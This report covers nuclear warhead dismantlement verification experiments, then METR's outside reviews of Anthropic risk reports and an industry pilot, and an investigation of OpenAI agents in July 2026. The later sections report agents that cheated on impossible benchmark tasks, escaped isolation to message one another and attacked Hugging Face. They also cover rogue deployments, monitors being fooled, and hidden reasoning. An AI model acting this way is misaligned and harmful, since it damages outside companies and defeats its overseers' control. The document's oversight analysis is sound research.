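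By October there were no formal limits, tacit understandings or negotiations, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A few Cold War agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war remained, but they did not limit arsenals. The United States wanted China in any new agreement. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

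Few people expect American, Russian or Chinese inspectors to visit each other's bases soon. Igor Morić of Princeton and a co-author of *The Aftermath* have therefore proposed an agreement based on "cooperative technical means", in which states would use government or commercial satellites to monitor each other's launchers and bombers. The INF Treaty's rule about opening shelter roofs on request was an early version of this. Satellites could confirm how many launchers a country has, but counting the warheads on a missile still requires someone to remove its nose cone.

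## Experiments on how much an inspector must see: nuclear warhead dismantlement

New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. But *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* notes that past treaties provided no reliable way to verify that a country had dismantled the warheads themselves. Looking inside the weapon would convince an inspector best, but the owner wants to allow that least. The NPT also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so an inspector from a country without them must not learn how they work, even if the host is willing.

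Several governments have run experiments to find out how little an inspector can see and still reach a sound conclusion. The United States ran the largest, in 1967, using real weapons.

### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

In the 1960s the United States offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Both would obtain the uranium by destroying weapons in front of inspectors. American officials first wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn from the inspections, and they studied this in Field Test 34. The test was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran jointly from 1963 to try out arms control measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The results are in the agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear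 Weapons* (1969), a secret report that the government later declassified with deletions.

The test ran from June to October 1967 at four working weapons plants. The organisers used 40 weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, divided into four identical batches. Twenty-six inspectors worked in teams of two or four. They examined each weapon from the outside, left while plant staff dismantled it, and then checked the materials that came out. They had to call every weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

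The organisers built four kinds of fake, each designed to survive a certain amount of scrutiny. One was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in its nose and little else inside. Another was an artillery shell containing a uranium bar, and a third was a training bomb with steel in place of one of its nuclear stages. They expected the fourth, a mock nuclear warhead for the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to fool everyone.

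| Access | What the team could do | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Secret items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Measure the closed weapon and learn its weight | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Level 2 | Also look through open access doors and use a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Level 3 | Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Level 4 | Also study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

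Overall, the teams were right 48% of the time at level 1 and 80% at level 4. A team that called every weapon real without looking would have been right 56% of the time, more often than the teams at level 1. Inspectors at level 1 accepted 85% of the real weapons and 97% of the fakes, so their acceptance was no evidence that a weapon was real. At level 4 they accepted 95% of the real weapons and 38% of the fakes, so their acceptance multiplied the odds that a weapon was real by about two and a half.

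These rates depend heavily on which fakes the organisers chose to build. By design, inspectors should have caught none of the fakes at level 1, a quarter at level 2, half at level 3 and three-quarters at level 4. With more Hawk warheads in the batches, the X-ray teams would probably have done worse.

The last column counts secrets exposed during the whole operation, some of them more than once. Counting each secret only once, the total was 33 at the lowest access and 60 at the highest. Some secrets were exposed in unexpected ways. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of plutonium cores from empty shipping containers, and one team picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material in a work area, where later laboratory analysis of the sample revealed a secret.

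The agency thought a purpose-built plant could prevent most of this exposure by using universal tools, covering revealing features and crushing the leftover parts. By its estimate, level 1 would then expose one secret item instead of 34, but level 4 would still expose 59 because an X-ray plate shows the weapon itself.

No team in the field identified a whole batch correctly. The only perfect score came from a later paper exercise, in which specialists from weapons laboratories read descriptions of the weapons, including what a person with complete access to the dismantling would see. Some of these specialists were only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with full force.

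### Cheating in the host's laboratory

Inspectors also had to check that the uranium and plutonium were as pure and as enriched as the hosts claimed. They did this in the plants' own laboratories. Staff there secretly cheated on 187 of the 504 steps in the analysis, and the inspectors caught seven of these.

At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant, staff adjusted an instrument by remote control so that it showed about 2% more uranium-235 than the sample contained. In another trick, the inspectors put their own sample into an instrument that heated a hidden one instead. Most of the seven detections resulted from accidents. A doctored instrument malfunctioned and reported far less iron than the inspectors could see settling in their solution, and a technician mentioned in front of them that someone had changed a part the night before. Three professional scientists then tried the same analyses and caught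 none of the 12 tricks played on them.

Letting inspectors do the work themselves instead of watching the technicians made little difference. In the later trials, inspectors kept custody of the samples, but the host still controlled the instruments. The agency recommended that inspectors have a laboratory under their complete control. The alternative was to send the samples home, as inspectors in Iraq could after 1991. But a sample that leaves the country can reveal the weapon's exact composition, so the agency also proposed blending the uranium first.

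### Americans on both sides

All the inspectors were American military officers, one of them retired. They had ten days' training, which included a refresher on how American weapons were built. Soviet inspectors would have known less about what an American bomb should look like, so the test may overstate how many fakes they would have caught. But Moscow would probably have sent professional weapons designers, and they would not have been told to give the host the benefit of the doubt.

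The hosts were also easier to inspect than real ones might be. They made no attempt to hide secrets, because counting the secrets was one purpose of the test, and the agency called their cheating relatively unsophisticated. The test is therefore better evidence about the order of the four levels than about how often a real inspector would be fooled. The laboratory result applies more readily to real inspections, because if simple tricks fooled professionals who knew that cheating was possible, a determined government could presumably do at least as well.

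Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted from the start that the test was worthwhile. In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo to the commissioners, they wrote that X-rays had revealed a great deal of design information without assuring anyone that the weapons were real. Positive assurance would mean firing the weapons, "which we do not regard as either an acceptable or sensible technique". Guarding those secrets was part of the commission's job, but the figures support the staff's view.

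The memo also recorded that the government had decided it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the promised uranium and plutonium went to peaceful uses. Inspectors can verify a treaty written that way with accurate scales and a trustworthy laboratory, without looking inside a bomb.

### Britain, Norway and the Odin bomb

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint research on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles to avoid passing on real secrets. Norwegians played "Torland", which had ten "Odin" bombs to dismantle, and the British played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The core of the mock bomb was a source of radioactive cobalt.

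The hosts used managed access throughout. They took away phones and watches, checked the inspectors with a metal detector, covered sensitive tools and read every page of the numbered notepads they had issued. They also supplied the instruments used inside the secure area, and their staff took the readings while the inspectors watched.

The inspectors could not see the dismantling, so they relied on a chain of custody, an unbroken record that the object at the end is the one that went in at the beginning. It resembles the continuity of knowledge that the IAEA lost in Iran, but for an object that moves and that nobody may look at. The inspectors built it in steps:

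1. They swept the empty room for radiation and sealed the places through which someone might remove material.
2. They checked that the closed container said to hold the bomb gave off the expected radiation.
3. After each stage of dismantling, they repeated the check on the container said to hold the core, and sealed it.
4. They monitored everything else that left the room, to make sure that it was not radioactive.
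5. They swept the room again at the end.

If nothing radioactive had left in any other container and nothing radioactive remained in the room, the core had to be in the sealed container. To stop the hosts from swapping seals, the inspectors added glitter in glue, which sets in a random pattern. They compared photographs of the pattern at their own station, using their own software.

Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. A covered tool could have hidden shielded material. Even so, the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process.

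The inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb, a difficulty Norway and Britain call the "initialization problem". The hosts provided serial numbers and an edited history of the weapon, but these came from the party under inspection. If the object had been a dummy from the start, even a perfect chain of custody would not have revealed it.

The working paper mentions no planned deception, so the inspectors' confidence cannot be checked for accuracy, as the 1967 verdicts could. Cooperation also seems to have influenced that confidence. In December 2010 the two countries reversed roles at a British nuclear weapons site, and the organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. The Norwegian inspectors got no building plans and could not learn how the containers were made. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The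 United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they left with an incomplete picture and could not work out a suitable way to inspect. The two countries warned that inspectors who come to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the evidence.

The United States and Britain ran their own exercise in 2010 and 2011, playing two fictional nuclear powers. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two sides negotiated the equipment and the rules before a visit to verify the dismantling of one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from this review that the participants' confidence was easily disrupted.

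### A box that answers yes or no

In 2009 the inspectors checked the bomb's radiation with an information barrier. This is a device, together with rules for using it, that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes an agreed test. The British and Norwegian version had a radiation detector and a box of electronics. It lit a green lamp if it found enough of the declared material and a red one if it did not, then deleted the data.

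By 2012 the two countries had a version for real plutonium, which they tried on samples at Dounreay in Scotland. It tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, since weapons normally use plutonium with a high proportion of plutonium-239. The inspector never learned the ratio. However, a pass shows only that such plutonium is present, so a state could pass the test by putting a lump of it in an empty casing.

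Both sides also have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green whatever is inside the container. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) lists certification among the requirements for any inspection system, meaning that the host satisfies itself about the equipment before agreeing to its use. The inspector needs the equivalent assurance, called authentication.

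Britain and Norway tried to meet both needs by designing the box together from ordinary commercial parts. Before use, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any part and could then take the original apart. After use, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the data, the part they would most want to see. The two countries wrote the software in two programming languages to learn which was easier to check. In 2015 they still described the box as a research tool and thought it would be hard to use in a real inspection.

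### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Physicists at Princeton tried to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique that may have applicability* (2016) describes the first physical experiment, which Sébastien Philippe led.

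The detectors were tubes of gel holding tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They contain no electronics to tamper with, and the bubbles from one exposure add to those from the last. In an invented example, a neutron beam makes 1,200 bubbles in a detector with nothing in front of it, 500 behind one part of a warhead, and 700 behind another. The owner secretly preloads the two detectors with 700 and 500 bubbles before the inspector arrives. With a genuine warhead in the beam, both detectors end up at about 1,200, a number the inspector already knew. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles in the first detector, that detector shows 1,300.

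The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything about the object either, so the owner makes the preload with neutrons too. The total then varies by chance just as it would with no object there.

A dishonest owner could preload the detectors to match the fake. To guard against this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. If the owner has prepared one set for the fake and one for the reference, the inspector swaps them half the time, which makes both readings wrong. If both sets match the fake, the reference fails the test. An owner who cheats therefore escapes detection at most half the time, provided that a mismatch always shows. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of escaping is less than one in a thousand. A mismatch also reveals information about the objects' shape, so an owner who cheats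 risks giving away secrets.

Philippe's team used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium instead of a warhead. The team arranged the cubes under a cover in one "true" pattern and four false ones, with seven detectors behind them. With the true pattern, the counts varied around the expected total of about 1,200 as chance would predict. The test clearly exposed three of the false patterns, which had the cubes reversed, a steel cube added or a steel cube removed. In the fourth, an aluminium cube had replaced a steel one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 13 times in 1,000. Inspectors who had agreed to reject an object only if that probability was below 10 in 1,000 would have accepted this fake, though they could have repeated the test or used more neutrons.

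The experiment involved no nuclear material, and the beam came from only one direction. Princeton University's list of open questions included safe use on real warheads and how an inspector can rely on preloads that only the owner has seen.

The method shows only that objects are the same. Ten identical dummies would match one another perfectly, so the inspector needs a reference warhead known to be real. The usual suggestion is to take one from a missile in active service that the inspector has the right to choose, because a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. This also requires a chain of custody from the missile's silo to the test room. The method does not reveal warheads that the owner never presents.

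### Later designs

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* tested another kind of neutron measurement, one that is highly sensitive to which isotopes an object contains. The host adds a filter to the beam without telling the inspector its thickness, so the inspector can learn at most the combined contents of the object and the filter. By the paper's estimate, a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make that total useless to a spy.

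*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the inspector make the bubble detectors. Before handing them over, the inspector shines a laser through each one at random points and angles and keeps the resulting patterns private, as a fingerprint that the host cannot copy. The host can X-ray the detectors and destroy a random selection to see what is inside.

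*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) is about using neural networks on encrypted measurements. It distinguishes fakes with the wrong materials from fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape. According to the paper, nobody has yet fully worked out an optimal procedure despite decades of research. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports a more hopeful conclusion. Participants from countries with and without nuclear weapons went through the stages of an inspection and concluded that existing ideas should make it possible for several countries to monitor dismantlement together, although tough challenges remained.

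## Reviewing an AI developer's documents from outside: METR and the risk reports of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders who want to know whether an AI model is dangerous have had to rely much more on documents than the inspectors in the warhead experiments, who had an object to examine. The most detailed of these documents are risk reports, in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR, one of the two evaluators that sent researchers to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, has reviewed several such reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff worked mainly from papers that Anthropic sent them and from its answers to their questions.

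### The evaluator and the reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR accepts no payment for assessing companies, but it discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and credit for using them. A company in a dispute with METR could withdraw that access.

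Risk reports grew out of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on safeguards for more capable models. The policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model became able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The case had to identify the dangers from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. In 2025 the company wrote a pilot version as practice, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

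In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had decided that the model did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and promised to publish Risk Reports covering all its deployed models.

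### What METR read in 2025

The pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting a weakness in the company's code or poisoning the data used to train its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks to carry out a complicated plan, could not reliably hide its reasoning while trying, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

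METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the reviewers received. They read the full report beside the version that Anthropic planned to publish, so they could see every passage it meant to remove. They also had a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. From 20 August a small group at METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also let the group talk to another evaluator, Apollo Research, about its tests of an early version of Opus 4, which gave them one of their few sources that Anthropic did not control.

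METR thought the redactions were justified. They were small, and each was marked in the published text. They covered details that could help rivals or people who wanted to misuse Anthropic's models, such as how the company trained them and filtered the training data.

### The assurance checklist

A reader of a supplier's report learns only what the supplier decided to include. To get beyond this, METR used an assurance checklist, as it had when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The checklist set out assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. They included the following:

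- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, which would make tests understate what it could do.
- The model had no surprising features, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies, that METR did not know about.
- The model did not do so much computation between one visible word and the next that it could work out something complicated there unobserved.
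- Nobody at Anthropic knew of a reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test at any point in its training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

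The last item resembles a state's assurance that its nuclear declaration is complete. It makes a knowing omission a false statement, though it does not help a reviewer find the omission. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong or incomplete could object. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle. Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no relevant complaints. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

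To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers.

One interview is a small sample. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the relevant staff knew an answer was false and would say so. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee would expose it 10% of the time, and interviewing ten would expose it about 65% of the time. Volunteers are not a random sample. Employees also cannot contradict a mistake that nobody in the company has noticed.

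### The answer that Anthropic corrected

Anthropic had in fact made a mistake of that kind. Models such as Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to keep them but stop writing them down. The checklist therefore covered training pressure on the written reasoning.

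Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the problem when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When METR announced its review on X, it said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its staff.

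METR's reviewers had asked a specific question without looking at any training code, and someone at Anthropic had gone back to check. In 1995, by contrast, UNSCOM's experts suspected that Iraq had responded to their questions about growth medium by adjusting its figures to explain the gap. A supplier learns from a reviewer's questions where its account is weak, and can then either correct the account or disguise the weakness. A reviewer who sees only the revised papers may find it hard to tell which the supplier has done.

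Anthropic's revisions also dealt with many of METR's other objections. An earlier version of the review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version had three and nine. METR called an issue significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. It found no "critical" issues, which would have changed that conclusion. The counts are only a rough measure of improvement, because some issues in the final version were new and Anthropic had settled others in conversation.

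Three significant issues remained, one of which followed from the correction. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned not to put misaligned reasoning into words, particularly under training pressure. METR also thought that the model might recognise tests without reasoning about it, so its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence of alignment. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how complicated it would be for a model to sabotage its safety research or poison its training data, and that depends on the company's precautions. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the model's limited abilities.

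### What METR had to take on trust

Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It supported this with estimates of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power. A model trained with twice the computing power of another, and with algorithms three times as efficient, would have six times the effective compute. Anthropic gave METR its estimates and later some details of how it had made them, but METR could not directly verify their accuracy. An inspector with the powers that UNSCOM had in Iraq might have compared the estimates with the logs of training runs or the bills for computing time.

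Anthropic removed these estimates from the public report, and METR agreed that it should. But METR said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were these estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The public therefore has to rely on METR on this point, and METR had to rely on Anthropic.

METR wrote in its announcement on X, but not in the review itself, that it had had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". It did not suggest that Anthropic had tried to do this. METR also distinguished the review, in which it criticised a case made by Anthropic, from a full independent assessment, in which the evaluator would build its own case for or against a model's safety.

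Anthropic also read METR's review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would look only for confidential information.

### Sixteen employees and one survey

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident in this conclusion.

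METR was more critical of Anthropic's next report, the Risk Report of February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the tests that Anthropic used to measure this ability were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR began its review on 6 March, and Anthropic sent it the survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and an internal review of the report.

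The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would both choose that answer, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the chance was very low.

The survey result was not unanimous at first, because five of the 16 staff chose other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had thought less of the model's abilities on reflection. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objects that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread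 the question, and correcting mistakes only among the five biases the result towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges. It also criticised the survey's wording. Staff knew from the opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

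Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other sciences. METR found this plausible but thought Anthropic should justify it. Anthropic also looked only for full automation, but METR pointed out that progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI systems wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

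METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because it had additional evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field of science. Public use provides this kind of reassurance only for models that a company has released, not for a more capable model that only the company's staff can use.

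METR published two versions of the review on 8 May 2026. It recommends the original, which covers the Risk Report as Anthropic issued it. The updated version omits two issues that METR expected Anthropic to correct. The more serious was Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic had told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it contacted for follow-up never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. The other issue was Anthropic's omission of the word "modest" when it described the improvements to the model's tools.

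Publishing both versions lets readers see what the reviewer found before the supplier fixed it. Readers of the October 2025 review know that there were originally six significant issues, but they cannot look up the ones that no longer appear.

Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if none appeared. METR wanted future agreements to cover redaction only. That autumn it reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's next Risk Report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains at the outset that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions.

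A developer could also game the process by looking for a lenient reviewer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested an external review of the August report.

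### Four companies and a questionnaire

Late in 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had proposed a more ambitious plan to assess each AI company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the assessments into a public account of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

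Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered a questionnaire about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. This went beyond a review of documents, because METR could test the models itself.

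METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

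METR relied partly on the companies' own statements. It thought that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because all four companies said that their models could not carry out long chains of reasoning in any other form. METR could test this claim to some extent by measuring how well the models performed without writing their reasoning down, since a model that could reason at length in a hidden form should do better than expected. The companies also said that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. That is harder to check from a finished model, and Anthropic had already been wrong about its own training in its first answer in 2025.

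METR also used the findings of one of its researchers, who had spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed how easy this was.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a METR staff member who ran the exercise, describes how the questionnaires worked. METR had to decide in advance what argument about risk it wanted to make, then write questions with an obvious connection to it. It could ask whether a model had a particular feature, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained it. METR's contacts at the companies sent the answers up to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff looked at them. METR then received what the post calls a "Very Official Response". A friend of the author compared this to auditing a building's security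 by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" instead of reading the blueprints.

Secrecy also limited discussion within METR. For months, only a handful of its staff could see everything the companies had sent. When a wider group could discuss the material, its members raised considerations the small group had missed.

### Leaving without telling anyone

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce its departure.

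Suppose six companies join and METR's private reports on two of them are alarming. If those two leave, the public reads about four companies and has no way of knowing there were six. A reader who takes the four as typical will think the industry is safer than it is. Announcing a departure would tell readers that something was missing, though it would not prove that METR had found something bad, since a company might leave because of the workload or a worry about trade secrets. When North Korea refused the IAEA access to two sites in 1993, the refusal was public and became part of the case against the country.

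This bias does not affect METR's finding that agents at the participating companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. Including any company that left would, if anything, probably make the picture worse. METR's more reassuring finding, that the agents could not have made such deployments robust, applies only to the companies that stayed.

The option to leave could also influence the report even if no company used it. A company that disliked a passage could threaten to leave, and an evaluator that wanted all four to stay would have a reason to soften its wording before anyone complained.

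METR acknowledged such pressures. It said it offered the silent exit because its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it was slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR stood by its conclusions, but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

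There is a reasonable case for letting companies leave quietly in a first attempt. No law obliged them to take part, and a company that feared public embarrassment halfway through might never have joined. The pilot gave METR more direct access to non-public information than its earlier evaluations had, and covered four of the largest developers. The argument weakens as the exercise becomes routine, because by then a company's absence should be noticeable and its reasons for wanting to leave quietly matter more.

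The METR author would prefer companies to open all their research to one another and to outside scientists, but concedes that this would destroy valuable trade secrets and expects to settle for outside audits. Of the methods METR had tried so far, the author was most enthusiastic about placing evaluators inside the companies.

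## Outside researchers inside OpenAI's offices, July and August 2026

Staff from METR and Redwood Research did two separate jobs inside OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026. In one, they investigated an attack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out on another company. In the other, they tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Both jobs gave them much more access than a document review would have, though on terms OpenAI set.

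### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI meant to keep each agent cut off from the others and from the internet. But the benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, mostly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

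OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and made the incident public two days later. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside investigators to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data.

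### What OpenAI agreed to

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement the next day, and the work began that evening. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. Their report describes the terms (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back for 5–6 and 15–16 August, so they spent six days on its premises in all.

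The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. Several subjects were out of scope:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the agents had broken into its systems
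- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and what it planned to change
- how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances

OpenAI also set the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the researchers studied, because nearly all their data came from that week.

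The limits excluded much of what bears on OpenAI's own conduct. In its separate report on the incident, OpenAI traced the messages between agents back to May. On 27 June one of its security tools raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were passing messages, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal store of software packages. It took the store offline, made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The 27 June alert fell within the agreed dates, but the researchers had no mandate to judge how OpenAI handled it.

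The agents also continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the outside investigation covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. OpenAI said it had hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

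The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They could not search its systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff supplied it. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth. The outside researchers could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The outside researchers also could not analyse training data, the other kind of access that The Decoder mentioned.

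### Measuring what was missing

The researchers started with part of the agents' message board and about 80 transcripts, each the log of one agent's run, including its actions and the reasoning it wrote down. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a copy of the whole board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The board had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, which the researchers pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

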